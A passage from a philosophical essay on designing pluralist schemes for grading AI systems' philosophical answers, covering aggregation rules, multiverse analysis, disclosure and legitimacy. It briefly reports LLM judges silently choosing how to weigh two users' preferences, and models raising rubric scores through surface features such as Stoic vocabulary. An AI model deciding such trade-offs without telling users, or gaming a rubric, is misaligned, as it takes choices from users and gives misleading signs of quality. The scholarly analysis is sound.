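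Bentham's Bulldog considers the plan arguably the most promising one but has doubts about it. Success on checkable questions might mostly require simple theories that fit the data, while ethics might also require the right starting intuitions. Careful reasoning can make a set of beliefs more consistent without correcting a mistake they all share. Bentham's Bulldog replies to these doubts by suggesting that a superintelligent system might have better intuitions than people, because it would be free of common human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem that is hard to picture. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests combining the views of the most successful systems, so that one system's peculiarities don't determine the whole result.

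The problem with starting intuitions seems more serious than this reply allows. Two systems could make identical forecasts and prove the same theorems, yet one could hold that mourning rites have value in themselves and the other that they matter only if they comfort someone. Scores on the checkable questions couldn't separate them, because they differ only about something the test leaves out. Removing a bias about scale wouldn't help, and combining the two systems would only average their views.

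The test probably suits traditions that treat philosophy as continuous with science, including much analytic philosophy. It also suits parts of Nyāya, because people can check whether an inference holds or a witness is reliable. Confucian claims about how a ruler's example affects his subjects can partly be tested, but claims about what a son owes his father cannot. A phenomenologist's description of grief could be accurate without predicting anything. A constitution that scores well on mathematics might score badly on predicting how mourners feel, so whoever chooses the questions can influence which way of reasoning wins.

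### Who chooses the rule when a model decides

If builders don't assign someone to settle conflicts between traditions, an LLM judge may end up settling them. Du (2026) tested this in an August preprint, *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, using language models that advised two people on a joint choice. Each person had rated five options. In the cases that matter most, the option with the highest total rating was not the one with the highest minimum rating. In one example, the two people rated option C at 1 and 9 and option D at 4 and 4, so C had the higher total but D left neither person very dissatisfied.

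Du generated 1,000 random sets of ratings and built another 1,000 from real film ratings. In each group, 600 sets contained such a conflict. Du gave every set to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus under three different instructions, which produced 18,000 responses. The first instruction asked only for a joint recommendation. The second told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to consult the user if reasonable methods would give different results. The third let the model choose a reasonable method and asked it to explain its choice briefly.

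When the instructions did not say who should choose the method, the models still recommended a single option in 93.3% to 97.9% of the conflict cases. When users kept that choice, GPT recommended a single option once in 1,200 cases and the other models never did. When users delegated it, all three models always recommended a single option, but they often chose different ones. The table shows how often a model that made a recommendation picked the option with the highest total.

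| Model | Random ratings, no instruction | Random ratings, delegated | Film ratings, no instruction | Film ratings, delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

The models could apply the methods when Du told them which one to use, choosing correctly in all 1,500 trials. But they did not seem to have a fixed policy of their own. When Du repeated an identical request on 250 conflict cases, GPT changed its choice in 8% of them, Qwen in 10% and Claude in 20.4%.

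The models almost always refused to choose when users kept the choice, which is unsurprising because the instruction told them to consult the users. The results without any instruction are more informative for a grading scheme. The two methods correspond to taking the mean and the minimum of the marks, so a judge that is given marks from several traditions and asked for the better essay may well choose between those rules without telling anyone. Builders should therefore specify the rule, or tell the judge to return the case to them when reasonable rules disagree.

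The study covers only the mildest of the three conflicts. Two people rated every option on a shared scale, and neither disputed that each option belonged on the list or that the scale applied to it. The study doesn't show how a judge would handle a blank from the analytic graders or the question about the stolen sheep.

Even in simple cases, models differ in how often they leave a decision to the user. Du included cases where the two people had different favourites but both methods chose the same option. When the choice remained with users, Claude made a recommendation in 65.3% of these cases, Qwen in 20.3% and GPT in 1%. GPT's low rate is defensible, because some third method might have chosen differently. But builders who used GPT as a judge would have to settle many more disputes themselves than builders who used Claude.

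## Whether the choices bring back a privileged framework

The people who build a pluralist scheme want to avoid judging every tradition by the standards of one. But they need standards of their own to make the choices described so far. If those standards come from one tradition, the builders may still be judging the others by it.

### The argument in numbered steps

1. Nobody can build a pluralist grading scheme without making meta-level choices.
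2. Anyone who makes such a choice for a reason relies on some standard for choosing well.
3. That standard belongs to a particular tradition or to none.
4. If it belongs to a particular tradition, the scheme privileges that tradition.
5. If it belongs to none, nothing explains why the traditions should accept its authority.
6. Therefore, every pluralist scheme either privileges a tradition or relies on a standard whose authority nobody has explained.

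The first two premises are hard to deny. A builder could set the weights by lottery, but would still have to decide which traditions to include and why a lottery is fair.

Premise 3 is weaker, because a standard can belong to several traditions at once. Analytic philosophers and Nyāya debaters both expect reasons for a claim, and scholars in all four traditions object to misquotation. A builder who relies on a shared standard doesn't favour any one of the traditions that share it, but may still disadvantage a tradition that doesn't.

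Premise 4 generalizes too quickly from a single choice to the whole scheme. Builders might take their list of traditions from a historian of Chinese thought, their rubric format from educational testing and their averaging rule from economics. Each choice would then have a source, but no single source would govern them all. In practice, though, the same few people usually make most of the choices, so the standards behind those choices may well have a common source.

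### Who chooses the choosers

Builders could try to avoid relying on their own standards by letting representatives of the traditions make the choices. But someone has to pick the representatives. If a second group picks them, someone has to pick that group, and so on. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. A people cannot vote on who belongs to it, because it would first have to know who may vote. Frederick Whelan gave a well-known statement of the problem in 1983 and concluded that democratic theory could not solve it.

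Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, disputes this conclusion. He distinguishes democracy as a method for making decisions from democracy as an ideal, and argues that the democratic tradition can solve the problem. A vote can't settle who may take part in it, but an ideal could, such as the ideal that everyone affected by a decision should have a say. In a grading scheme, the people affected might include philosophers whose tradition could gain or lose students because of the scores.

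This would end the regress, but only by adopting a standard, which builders need according to premise 2. A Confucian who thinks that only learned people should decide what good scholarship is could reasonably reject that standard.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar argument about AI systems that would take their ethics from society. One such proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have a superintelligent system work out what people would want if they were as intelligent as it is. Part of the appeal is that programmers would not impose their own ethics on everyone else. Baum replies that they would still have to make three sets of decisions:

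- **Standing**: whose views count, which corresponds to admission in a grading scheme.
- **Measurement**: how to find out what those views are, which corresponds roughly to writing rubrics and choosing graders.
- **Aggregation**: how to combine the views, which corresponds to choosing weights and a rule.

The way designers measure people's views can matter as much as whose views they count. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, in which the rates ranged from −6% to infinity. At a negative rate, future gains matter more than present ones, and at an infinite rate they don't matter at all. Baum also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned her values from her driving would speed, while one that learned them from a questionnaire would save energy, and either car's designers could say that it follows her views.

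Baum argues that designers cannot leave these decisions to the process, because the process has to start from some answer. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. This supports Baum's point that the first electorate matters. It also shows that an electorate can vote to reduce its own share of power, so those who choose first need not stay in control.

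Builders need a further standard to recognize cheating. Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* considers people who try to change society's values in order to influence an AI that follows them. Some of these attempts may be good and others bad, and telling them apart requires an ethical standard. Likewise, when the developer of System A argues for admitting a tradition that happens to favour A, the builders need some idea of what counts as a good reason to add a tradition.

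### Four meanings of "privileged"

The force of the argument depends on what "privileged" means. To call a set of standards privileged could mean that:

- it came first, because the builders relied on it before any other tradition had a say
- it decides outcomes, because a different set would have produced a different winner
- it is exempt from criticism, because the other traditions cannot judge it
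- the builders assume that it is true

The argument shows at most that some standards came first. Those standards decide the outcome of some comparisons, such as the one between A and B, where a slightly higher weight for analytic philosophy changes the winner. They would not decide it if every tradition preferred the same system. The premises don't show that the builders' standards are exempt from criticism, since builders can use a standard to set up the scheme and then invite Confucians to attack it. Builders also don't have to assume that their standards are true, since they might adopt equal weights as a provisional guess.

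A pluralist should worry most about standards that decide outcomes but that other traditions cannot judge. The argument doesn't prove that every scheme has such standards, but a scheme can easily acquire them through neglect. For example, graders normally mark the answers but not the formula that combines their marks, which is exempt from their criticism only because nobody arranged for them to review it.

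### Pluralism as a view of its own

The decision to count several traditions can itself come from one tradition. For example, the Jain doctrine of *anekāntavāda*, which underlies Haribhadra's verdicts on his rivals, holds that each school grasps part of a many-sided reality. On this view, a Vedāntin who says that only one reality ultimately exists has noticed what all things share, and a Buddhist who says that nothing lasts has noticed that things change. The Jain credits both with a partial truth but rejects their claim to describe the whole of reality. Jains can therefore treat their rivals generously and still judge them all by a Jain standard.

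A grading scheme can reduce a tradition that claims to have refuted the others to one view among several, by giving it one row in a table and a quarter of the weight. Pluralism disadvantages such a tradition more than it disadvantages a view that never claimed to replace its rivals. Coyne (2024), in *What's wrong with pluralism*, describes a small example of similar treatment in computer-aided design. He and some colleagues thought they had a radical challenge to accepted ideas about knowledge and method, but others quickly absorbed it as "yet another opinion" and the field's established practitioners carried on much as before.

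Researchers can even score AI systems on how pluralist they are. In *How much of a pluralist is ChatGPT?* (2026), researchers gave four chatbots a survey about conflicts between values and compared their answers with those of 335 people. According to Israel National News, the survey had 12 dilemmas on subjects such as faith, punishment and gender relations, and each chatbot took it 30 times. The researchers scored "both/and" reasoning about opposing values and willingness to preserve differences between people.

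The chatbots scored higher than people on the first and about the same on the second, but were less willing than people to preserve differences on some issues, such as capital punishment. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most pluralist of the four and ChatGPT 4o the least. Both models are long out of date.

The researchers regard pluralism as essential to democratic societies, and it is reasonable to want it from a chatbot that talks to millions of people. But the benchmark cannot be neutral between pluralists and their opponents. Someone who considers every execution a murder and wants to abolish the death penalty everywhere would presumably get a low score for preserving differences, however good their argument was. Mencius wanted to stop the doctrines of Mozi, the founder of Mohism, so a chatbot that reasoned faithfully as Mencius did would probably do badly too.

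Graders in a pluralist scheme don't have to reward pluralist answers in this way. Confucian graders could give the chatbot's imitation of Mencius 90 out of 100. The scheme is pluralist because it has a rule that their score doesn't settle how good the answer is, and Mencius might have objected to that rule.

### Replies to the argument

Thin rules of fairness, which favour no tradition, cannot settle most of the choices, though builders could claim to rely only on them. Such rules do exclude some abuses, such as changing the weights after seeing the scores. But equal weight for every tradition puts B ahead, while equal weight for every philosopher in the PhilPapers sample puts A ahead, and both designs satisfy a rule of equal treatment. Any reason for counting traditions instead of people goes beyond thin fairness, and others may reject it.

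Political philosophers face the same difficulty with the neutral state. In *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, Nagel recalls Robert Frost's joke about the liberal who cannot take his own side in an argument. Nagel calls this a bit harsh, but agrees that the basis of liberal impartiality is obscure.

Another reply is that a scheme can correct its own starting point. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea. If analytic philosophers founded a scheme and phenomenologists joined later, the newcomers could get the rubrics changed, then the grader pool, and eventually the weights. The scheme would have started from the founders' standards, but those standards would still be open to criticism.

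How well members can revise the scheme depends on the rules for making changes. Founders who hold half the votes can block any change that needs three quarters. One test would be to start the scheme twice with different founders. If the two versions became more alike as their members revised them, the starting point would matter less over time.

The American philosopher Richard Rorty would probably have told the builders to stop looking for a neutral starting point. He thought that people can only justify their beliefs by the standards of their own community, and that they should try to enlarge that community through conversation. Analytic philosophers could then say that they built the scheme, that it reflects what they have found worth hearing in other traditions, and that they intend to keep listening. This is honest, but it concedes that the scheme starts from the analytic tradition.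 A Nyāya scholar who asks why analytic philosophers should be in charge would learn how the scheme came about but get no reason to accept it.

Builders could also deny that privileging a framework is a fault. Astrologers' standards don't count for a quarter of the marks in astronomy, and this isn't considered a flaw. If some standards of philosophical work are better than others, the better ones should decide the outcome.

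This seems right for standards that most traditions already accept, such as quoting accurately. It is much less convincing where the traditions disagree, for example about whether an essay needs a new thesis. Analytic philosophers would have to show that novelty is the better standard without assuming that it is. MacIntyre's test, in which one tradition solves a problem that another recognizes but cannot solve, might sometimes show this. But a builder who already knew which standards were best would have little reason to consult other traditions. A pluralist scheme makes more sense for people who think some standards are better but aren't sure which.

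### Whether a pluralist rule passes its own test

Suppose the builders adopt the rule that a standard may decide a result only if every tradition in the scheme can accept it. The rule is itself a standard, and some traditions may not accept it.

Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar rule in politics. John Rawls held that the use of political power is legitimate only if it rests on principles that all reasonable citizens can accept. Steven Wall argued in 2002 that this kind of idea is self-defeating, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*. *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement* explains that Wall's objection relies on the view that a principle demanding public justification can be a genuine moral requirement only if it can itself be justified to the public. *Self-defeat and the foundations of public reason* notes that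 the idea of public justification is intensely controversial among people who seem perfectly reasonable.

Estlund (1998), in *The Insularity of the Reasonable*, distinguishes two problems that a rule like this could have. It could be self-defeating, meaning that it implies its own falsity, or self-excluding, meaning that it fails its own test for admission, which makes it unusable but not false. Estlund's example is a rule that political arguments may use only doctrines acceptable to all redheads. Many redheads would reject that rule, so it would exclude itself, but it would pass if they all happened to accept it.

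The builders' rule is therefore not self-defeating, but if the Confucians reject it, the builders are not permitted to use it. They could try to exempt the rule from its own requirement because it is a rule about other rules. Estlund considers such an exemption in the political case and finds no good reason for it. If it is wrong to impose a standard on people who reasonably reject it, it seems just as wrong to impose this one.

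Passing the test would not be enough either, because more than one group can pass. For a rule of this kind to be acceptable to everyone whose acceptance it requires, each member of the group must agree that all members, and nobody else, have a veto. Estlund calls such a group insular and says that a religious cult could be one.

In the invented example, suppose that analytic and Nyāya philosophers grant a veto only to each other, and that phenomenologists and Confucians do the same. Each pair then has a rule that passes its own test. If each pair grades the systems by its own standards and averages the scores, the first pair prefers A by 80 to 60 and the second prefers B by 67.5 to 45. Each pair can say that everyone it grants a veto has agreed.

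Estlund concludes that defenders of the political rule must claim that it is at least approximately true, as well as acceptable to reasonable people. They don't need to claim that any other part of the theory is true, so he calls the rule "a single point of contact with the moral truth". Builders of pluralist schemes would likewise have to say that these traditions really should count, and that a pair which excludes the others is mistaken. They would then be assuming that one standard is true, but that standard would still be open to criticism, because it would also have to be acceptable to the traditions.

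The comparison with politics has limits. Rawls was concerned with coercion, while a Nyāya scholar who dislikes a ranking of AI systems can usually ignore it. Builders could also adopt a weaker rule and commit only to counting the marks of several traditions. That rule doesn't require anyone's acceptance, so it cannot fail its own test when people reject it.

The builders can also apply a scheme's standards to the scheme itself more directly. The document that explains why these traditions count, and why they count equally, is philosophical writing, so the builders could submit it to their own graders. If the phenomenologists gave it 40, the builders would know who was unpersuaded and could ask why, though the score would not mean that the scheme contradicts itself.

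### Trying every reasonable design

Researchers can try many sets of choices and see how often the result changes, instead of defending one set. Steegen et al. (2016) call this a multiverse analysis. They applied it to a paper about fertility, religion and politics. Its first study had found that single women were less religious on the fertile days of their cycle, while women in relationships were more religious. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.012).

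To get this result, the original researchers had to decide which days count as fertile, how to estimate the date of a woman's next period, who counts as single, and whom to exclude. Steegen et al. listed alternatives, mostly from earlier papers by the same researchers and their collaborators, and ran the analysis with every consistent combination. Only 7 of 120 combinations produced a significant result. In a second, larger study, 88 of 210 did.

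The method also shows which choices matter most. In the results on social attitudes, the effect was almost always significant when women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" counted as single, and never when they counted as in a relationship.

The table below sorts 24 variants of the A and B comparison from the earlier sections. All start from the same eight marks and include at least two traditions.

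| What the builders change | A leads | B leads | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original design) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Which traditions they admit | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| How they split or merge traditions | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| How many graders each tradition has | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The weights | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The scale of the marks | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The aggregation rule | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **10** | **4** |

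This count also has a clone problem. Splitting analytic philosophy in two, giving it 40% of the weight and giving it twice as many graders as each other tradition all produce the same score of 68 to 63. Three of the ties all occur because two traditions prefer each system. If we count each of these groups once, B leads by 10 to 8, with two ties. The variants are also a poor sample of possible designs, because we introduced most of them in earlier sections to show how a choice can change the result.

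A multiverse analysis would combine the choices systematically. There are eleven ways to admit two or more of the four traditions. Pairing each with one of four aggregation rules, and keeping the weights equal, gives 44 designs.

| Rule | A leads | B leads | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Median | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Minimum | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Maximum | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| **All 44 designs** | **17** | **23** | **4** |

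B leads in more designs than A, but not in enough to call it the better system without defending particular choices. Of the choices about traditions, whether to include analytic philosophy affects the result most. A leads in 16 of the 28 designs that include it and in only 1 of the 16 that leave it out.

A stable result is possible. If a new System E got 75 from every tradition, it would beat B in all 44 designs. It would also beat B under any weights, because no tradition would prefer B to E. If even one tradition preferred B, a builder could reverse the result by putting nearly all the weight on that tradition.

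Such stability would show that E's lead doesn't depend on which of the four traditions has the most influence, so none of them would be privileged in the sense of deciding this outcome. It would not show that E is good at philosophy, and it wouldn't test anything that all 44 designs share, including the rubrics, the graders and the original list of four traditions. For example, if every rubric favoured short, explicit arguments, every design would have the same bias.

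Steegen et al. don't set a threshold for calling a result robust, and they describe the method as "inherently subjective" because someone has to judge which options are reasonable. That judgment can change whether A or B leads in more designs. If a builder drops the minimum as too harsh, 33 designs remain, and A leads in 16 of them and B in 13. If the builder instead drops the maximum as too lenient, B leads in 22 and A in 9.

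Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, offer a partial remedy by distinguishing options that researchers can defend from options they can treat as interchangeable. For example, psychologists can measure performance on a task by the share of correct answers or by a score that corrects for a bias towards one response. Both measures are defensible, but they are not interchangeable because they measure different things.

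The minimum and the maximum also answer different questions. The minimum shows whether any tradition considers a system poor, and the maximum shows whether any considers it outstanding, so a disagreement between them doesn't make either result unreliable. Builders should first decide which question they want to answer, then vary only the choices that leave it unchanged. But this decision is also a meta-level choice, and Short and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria for sorting options give researchers further freedom.

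*Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* warns that analysts can still add or omit options selectively, and proposes that a crowd help draw up the list. But someone would have to choose the crowd, so the regress of choosers starts again. The builders could reduce the problem by asking specialists in each of the four traditions to draw up a separate list of reasonable designs. If the same system came first under every list, it would matter much less who had chosen the designs. But the marks of A and B are so divided that the lists would probably produce different winners.

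## Whether disclosing the choices makes the scheme legitimate

Builders who cannot make their choices neutral can still publish them, so that anyone can see why System B beat System A and what would have reversed the result. Publishing the choices does not settle whether the scheme is legitimate. A legitimate scheme has a rightful claim to be accepted by the people it affects, including those who dislike its results. A phenomenologist who gets a full explanation of a ranking may still reasonably ask why she should accept it.

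### What full disclosure would contain

For each choice, the builders would have to say what they decided, which alternatives they rejected and why, who made the decision, and how another choice would change the result. The entry for the weights in the invented scheme might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | Each tradition has a quarter of the weight. |
| Rejected alternatives | Weights by number of philosophers, by size of literature or by relevance to the question |
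| Reason | Each tradition on the list represents a standard of good work, not a group of people. |
| Who decided | Two analytic philosophers and a statistician, before any system had answered |
| Effect on the result | B leads by 1.25 points. A would lead if analytic philosophy had more than 28% and the others shared the rest equally. |

The entry includes the timing because builders who set the weights after seeing the marks could have picked the winner. The last row takes the most work because the builders have to rerun the scoring. An analysis across many designs would let them fill it in for several choices at once, though.

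In their October 2026 survey, Wu and Bodhwani recommend some of this disclosure. They advise researchers who put safety limits on a pluralistic model to report what they constrain, who defines the constraint, and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. The same advice applies to grading. Builders who tell graders to fail any answer that cites scripture as evidence should say who wrote that rule and how many more Nyāya answers than analytic ones it eliminated. Wu and Bodhwani also want researchers to say whether they are estimating how common each view is or deliberately changing the balance. A scheme that gives equal weight to four traditions of very different sizes is deliberately changing the balance.

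In *Beyond Verdicts*, a paper from the major AI conference AAAI-26, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar make a rarer kind of disclosure. They review 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models, and say they do so from a philosophical perspective, which a footnote explains is that of "professional analytic moral philosophers and philosophically trained computer scientists". They also report that two team members screened the papers with help from Claude and ChatGPT, and that an OpenAI grant helped fund the work.

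Readers can learn from the footnote where to look for bias. For example, Snoswell and colleagues want a reasonable model to treat morally similar situations consistently, but someone has to decide which situations are similar. A model that advised reporting a stranger's theft but not a father's could look inconsistent to an analytic philosopher but consistent to a Confucian. On the choice of tradition, however, the footnote fills in only the row about who decided. It omits which other perspectives the team considered and how the conclusions might have differed if Confucians had written the review.

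### The case for disclosure

Disclosure lets outsiders find things that the builders missed or did not emphasize. Wu and Bodhwani classify 29 papers by the kind of pluralism they test and by whose views serve as the standard, and a paper can appear more than once. In the full set, standards based on a country or region outnumber those based on a social or demographic subgroup by 17 to 14, and the survey describes subgroup evaluation as less prevalent. But in an appendix that counts only the peer-reviewed papers, subgroup standards lead by 14 to 6. Anyone can check this, because the survey lists how it coded every paper. It also states that no second coder checked the decisions.

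Publishing a scheme's materials also lets other people correct it. Zhu and Lazar could rewrite *MoReBench*'s criteria only because the developers had released them. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a project in which community organizations in one city helped write criteria for judging AI-generated images of public spaces. Because the criteria and people's recorded preferences are available, residents can dispute and revise them as local priorities change.

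If the builders publish each tradition's marks, critics can build a rival scheme. Phenomenologists, for example, can apply their own weights without paying for new grading. A university that mainly teaches Confucian thought can ignore the total and read only the Confucian marks.

John Rawls gave a more principled reason in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he argued that principles of justice must be ones that people could all know about and openly accept as the basis of their society. This publicity condition rules out arrangements that work only as long as people misunderstand them. If the Nyāya graders would resign on learning that their marks counted half as much as everyone else's, the scheme depends on their ignorance. Builders can also apply the condition before anyone complains, by asking whether they would be willing to publish their reasons. They would be unwilling to publish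 "We chose these weights because our sponsor makes System A." Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, though, and he did not think that publicity alone made a principle just.

### Why disclosure is not enough

Disclosing a bias does not remove it. If the builders gave analytic philosophy enough extra weight to put A ahead and said so, the phenomenologists would have the same complaint and better evidence for it. Critics of the Gourmet Report knew how it recruited its evaluators, and they objected to that method.

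People can also see a choice without having any power over it. Mushkani (2026) writes in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* that disclosure "does not by itself transfer authority". A document may list the categories a system uses without showing that the people affected could have changed them. Mushkani distinguishes consultation, which only lets people speak, from stronger rights, such as a veto or an appeal that a named decision-maker must answer.

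In the project on public spaces, participants from 30 community organizations proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria. The project then collected 37,710 comparisons between images. The training method needed a winner for each pair, so the researchers used majority votes and discarded neutral judgments. They disclosed this, but if a participant thought two images were equally welcoming, that judgment still had no influence on the model. Mushkani proposes an audit to detect such problems, but acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that it improves outcomes.

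Builders also cannot disclose choices they do not notice. The forum commenter who suggested training a model on three analytic philosophers could have honestly published that list and still not seen its bias. To find such choices, builders could ask a specialist from each tradition to read the design and list its assumptions. This will reveal some hidden choices, but four specialists who all work in universities may share assumptions too.

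Even a complete document may not help its readers much. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford set out ten limitations of transparency, and their central concern is that people equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. *MoReBench*'s public dilemmas have 11,450 criteria. Reading them at a minute each would take about 190 hours, and the reader would still not know how the LLM judge applies them. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that transparency about government algorithms can make people dependent on experts, despite its promise to empower them. Likewise, a Sanskrit scholar who receives the code for scaling marks by variance may have to trust a statistician on whether it is fair to Nyāya.

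### Daniels and Sabin's four conditions

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin faced a similar problem in American health care. Insurers must refuse to pay for some treatments, and people disagree about which refusals are fair. In work that began in the 1990s, Daniels and Sabin argued that such limits can be legitimate if the decision process meets four conditions:

- **Publicity**: the decisions and the reasons for them are public.
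- **Relevance**: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would consider relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources.
- **Appeal**: people can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers can revise it in response to new evidence or arguments.
- **Enforcement**: someone makes sure that the process meets the other three conditions.

Suppose the builders of the invented scheme recruit 20 graders, five for each tradition, who read only English. They translate every answer into English and state all this on the first page of their report. Publicity also requires them to give a reason, so they add that bilingual specialists were too expensive.

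Cost is a relevant reason for working only in English, and a fair-minded Confucian might accept it if it is true. But the panel already needs about 1,000 hours to mark 200 answers, and having five bilingual specialists mark a tenth of them in Chinese would add only 25 hours. Builders who could fund 1,000 hours could probably fund another 25, so the Confucian has good grounds to reject the excuse. If the builders had said that serious philosophy happens in English anyway, they would have failed the relevance condition outright.

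Suppose a scholar in Beijing shows that B lost points because the translator rendered *ren* as "virtue". To meet the appeal condition, the builders need a deadline for answering and someone with the power to change the marks. For enforcement, the scheme's funder could withhold the final payment until the builders respond, or a conference could refuse to publish the ranking.

Disclosing the builders' choices on the first page therefore mostly meets one condition but does little to meet the other three. The relevance condition is harder to meet in philosophy than in health care. An insurer's members share a budget and broadly agree that they want to be healthy, but the four traditions disagree about what philosophy is for. Someone also has to decide who counts as fair-minded, which raises the problem of insular groups again.

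### When disclosure does harm

Requiring graders to explain themselves can make their grading worse. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* starts from Onora O'Neill's 2002 argument that people become evasive when they know everything they write will be public. Suppose a Confucian grader gives an answer about mourning a low mark because its tone is wrong. After decades of studying the classics, she recognizes this at once, but she cannot explain it to the analytic philosophers who will read her comments. On O'Neill's account, she might keep the low mark but attribute it to the answer's structure.

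Worse, Nguyen thinks, the grader may stop considering tone at all and mark only what outsiders can follow, so that the scheme loses the expertise she was hired for. He makes a similar argument about reasons that depend on a community's shared experience, which members may find hard to explain to outsiders. If 8 of B's 65 Confucian points depended on such reasons, dropping them would leave B with 57, and A would win overall by 62.5 to 61.75.

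A prejudiced grader could also claim that outsiders wouldn't understand. Nguyen accepts this, since privacy can conceal bias and corruption as well as skill. He does not think the conflict has a neat solution, but he considers close scrutiny most justified when the people being scrutinized are likely to be biased and the people scrutinizing them are careful and well-intentioned.

Who receives the information also matters. Nguyen considers disclosure to the general public more intrusive than disclosure to other experts. Graders could therefore explain their marks in full to specialists in their own tradition, preferably from a rival network, and publish only a short summary. Reviewers from another tradition might be unsuitable. In another paper, Nguyen reports Elijah Millgram's view that standards of argument differ so much between fields that an expert in one cannot tell real experts from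 fake ones in another.

His argument has much less force against disclosing the builders' own choices. Readers can follow a reason for using equal weights without having studied the *Analects* for decades. The builders can publish the full design and still protect the graders' detailed comments.

But publishing the design also has risks. According to *Transparency as Manipulation?*, disclosing an algorithm can create norms that people follow less critically, especially when the disclosure comes with a scientific-sounding story. Students might write Confucian essays to fit the published criteria and forget that a small committee chose those criteria.

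AI developers have a stronger incentive to fit the criteria. Nguyen describes how Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors, judged them mainly by how little they spent on overhead, such as staff and offices. The measure looked sensible to donors, so charities competed to cut these costs, and some ended up with too few workers to do their jobs well. A rubric can have the same effect on a model. Researchers have already used *MoReBench* in training, and Snoswell and colleagues hope that good evaluations of moral reasoning will become tools for training models to reason better. Of the 69 papers they reviewed, 66 used fixed test cases, and they warn that newer models may have seen widely available ones in training.

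Training on a rubric is harmless if the criteria capture what makes an answer good. If they don't, a model can raise its score without giving better answers. With StoicLLM's rubric, for example, a model could gain points for voice just by using more Stoic vocabulary. To find out whether a trained model had improved at philosophy or only at scoring well on the rubric, researchers could ask specialists who had never seen the rubric to compare its answers from before and after training.

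Builders could keep some material secret. *MoReBench* released only half of the 1,000 dilemmas in its main set, but outsiders can't check the hidden half. It may be better to publish each year's questions and rubrics after the systems have answered, then write new ones for the next year. This takes a great deal of expert time, and AI developers could still train their systems on the old rubrics to learn the writers' habits.

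### Consent, fair procedure and good results

How much disclosure adds to a scheme's legitimacy depends on what makes an authority legitimate. On a view associated with John Locke, people must have consented to it. Graders consent when they join the panel, and developers consent when they submit a system. Nobody can consent on behalf of the Nyāya school, most of whose authors died centuries ago, and someone who uses a model trained on the scores may never have heard of the scheme. Informed consent requires disclosure, but staying silent after reading a notice is not agreement. David Hume made a similar objection to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its country. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

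Theories of fair procedure, such as the one behind Daniels and Sabin's conditions, are about how decision-makers reach a decision. On this view disclosure matters a great deal, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether the builders followed their own rules. But traditions also disagree about fairness. A Confucian who thinks that learned people should judge scholarship may see no reason to give everyone a right to appeal.

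On a third approach, legitimacy depends on results. Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate for people if they act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following it than by judging for themselves. Someone who wants help with Nyāya texts but can't read Sanskrit might choose a better system by trusting the Nyāya score. If the scores are reliable enough, a scheme could be legitimate even if its choices were secret, and disclosure would mainly help people find out that it is legitimate. But judging whether a system's philosophy is better overall requires standards that the traditions dispute.

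Fair procedure seems the most promising basis for a grading scheme's legitimacy, because most of the people the scheme affects cannot consent to it and its overall results are hard to verify. But the results should still meet a minimum standard. If the Confucian rubric does not give higher scores to essays that Confucians consider good than to those they consider bad, even a perfect appeals process gives them no reason to accept the scores.

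### Leaderboards and training

The builders of a research leaderboard can probably justify it with little more than full disclosure, published marks and a way to report errors, because its readers are mostly researchers and developers who can ignore it or calculate their own ranking. A Nyāya scholar who dislikes the weights loses little while she argues about them.

The case is different if a company uses the scheme's total as the reward for training a chatbot with 100 million users. People who ask how to mourn a parent will then get answers influenced by the weights, and they can't see that influence or opt out of it. Rival schemes also offer less protection, because a phenomenologist who can publish different weights in an afternoon cannot train a competing model with them. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that large-scale training requires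 concentrated computing power, data and institutional authority, so dominant organizations have disproportionate influence over which preferences models learn.

Wu and Bodhwani accept that in high-stakes settings, predictive performance may not be enough to justify the rule for combining preferences, which may also need a participatory or institutional justification. For the chatbot, this could mean an appeals panel that has members from each tradition and can pause the use of a disputed rubric, with an outside body to enforce its rulings. Bao and colleagues include among legitimate stakeholders any group whose welfare or rights a system's decision materially affects, so users should have seats as well as philosophers. The company should pay all the members, since, as Mushkani warns, participation becomes a burden when organizers rely on unpaid work.

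A leaderboard's builders can say that their rubrics are for evaluation only, but a developer can copy a public rubric and train on it without telling anyone. Before publishing a rubric, the builders should therefore ask whether they would want a company to train a widely used model on it.
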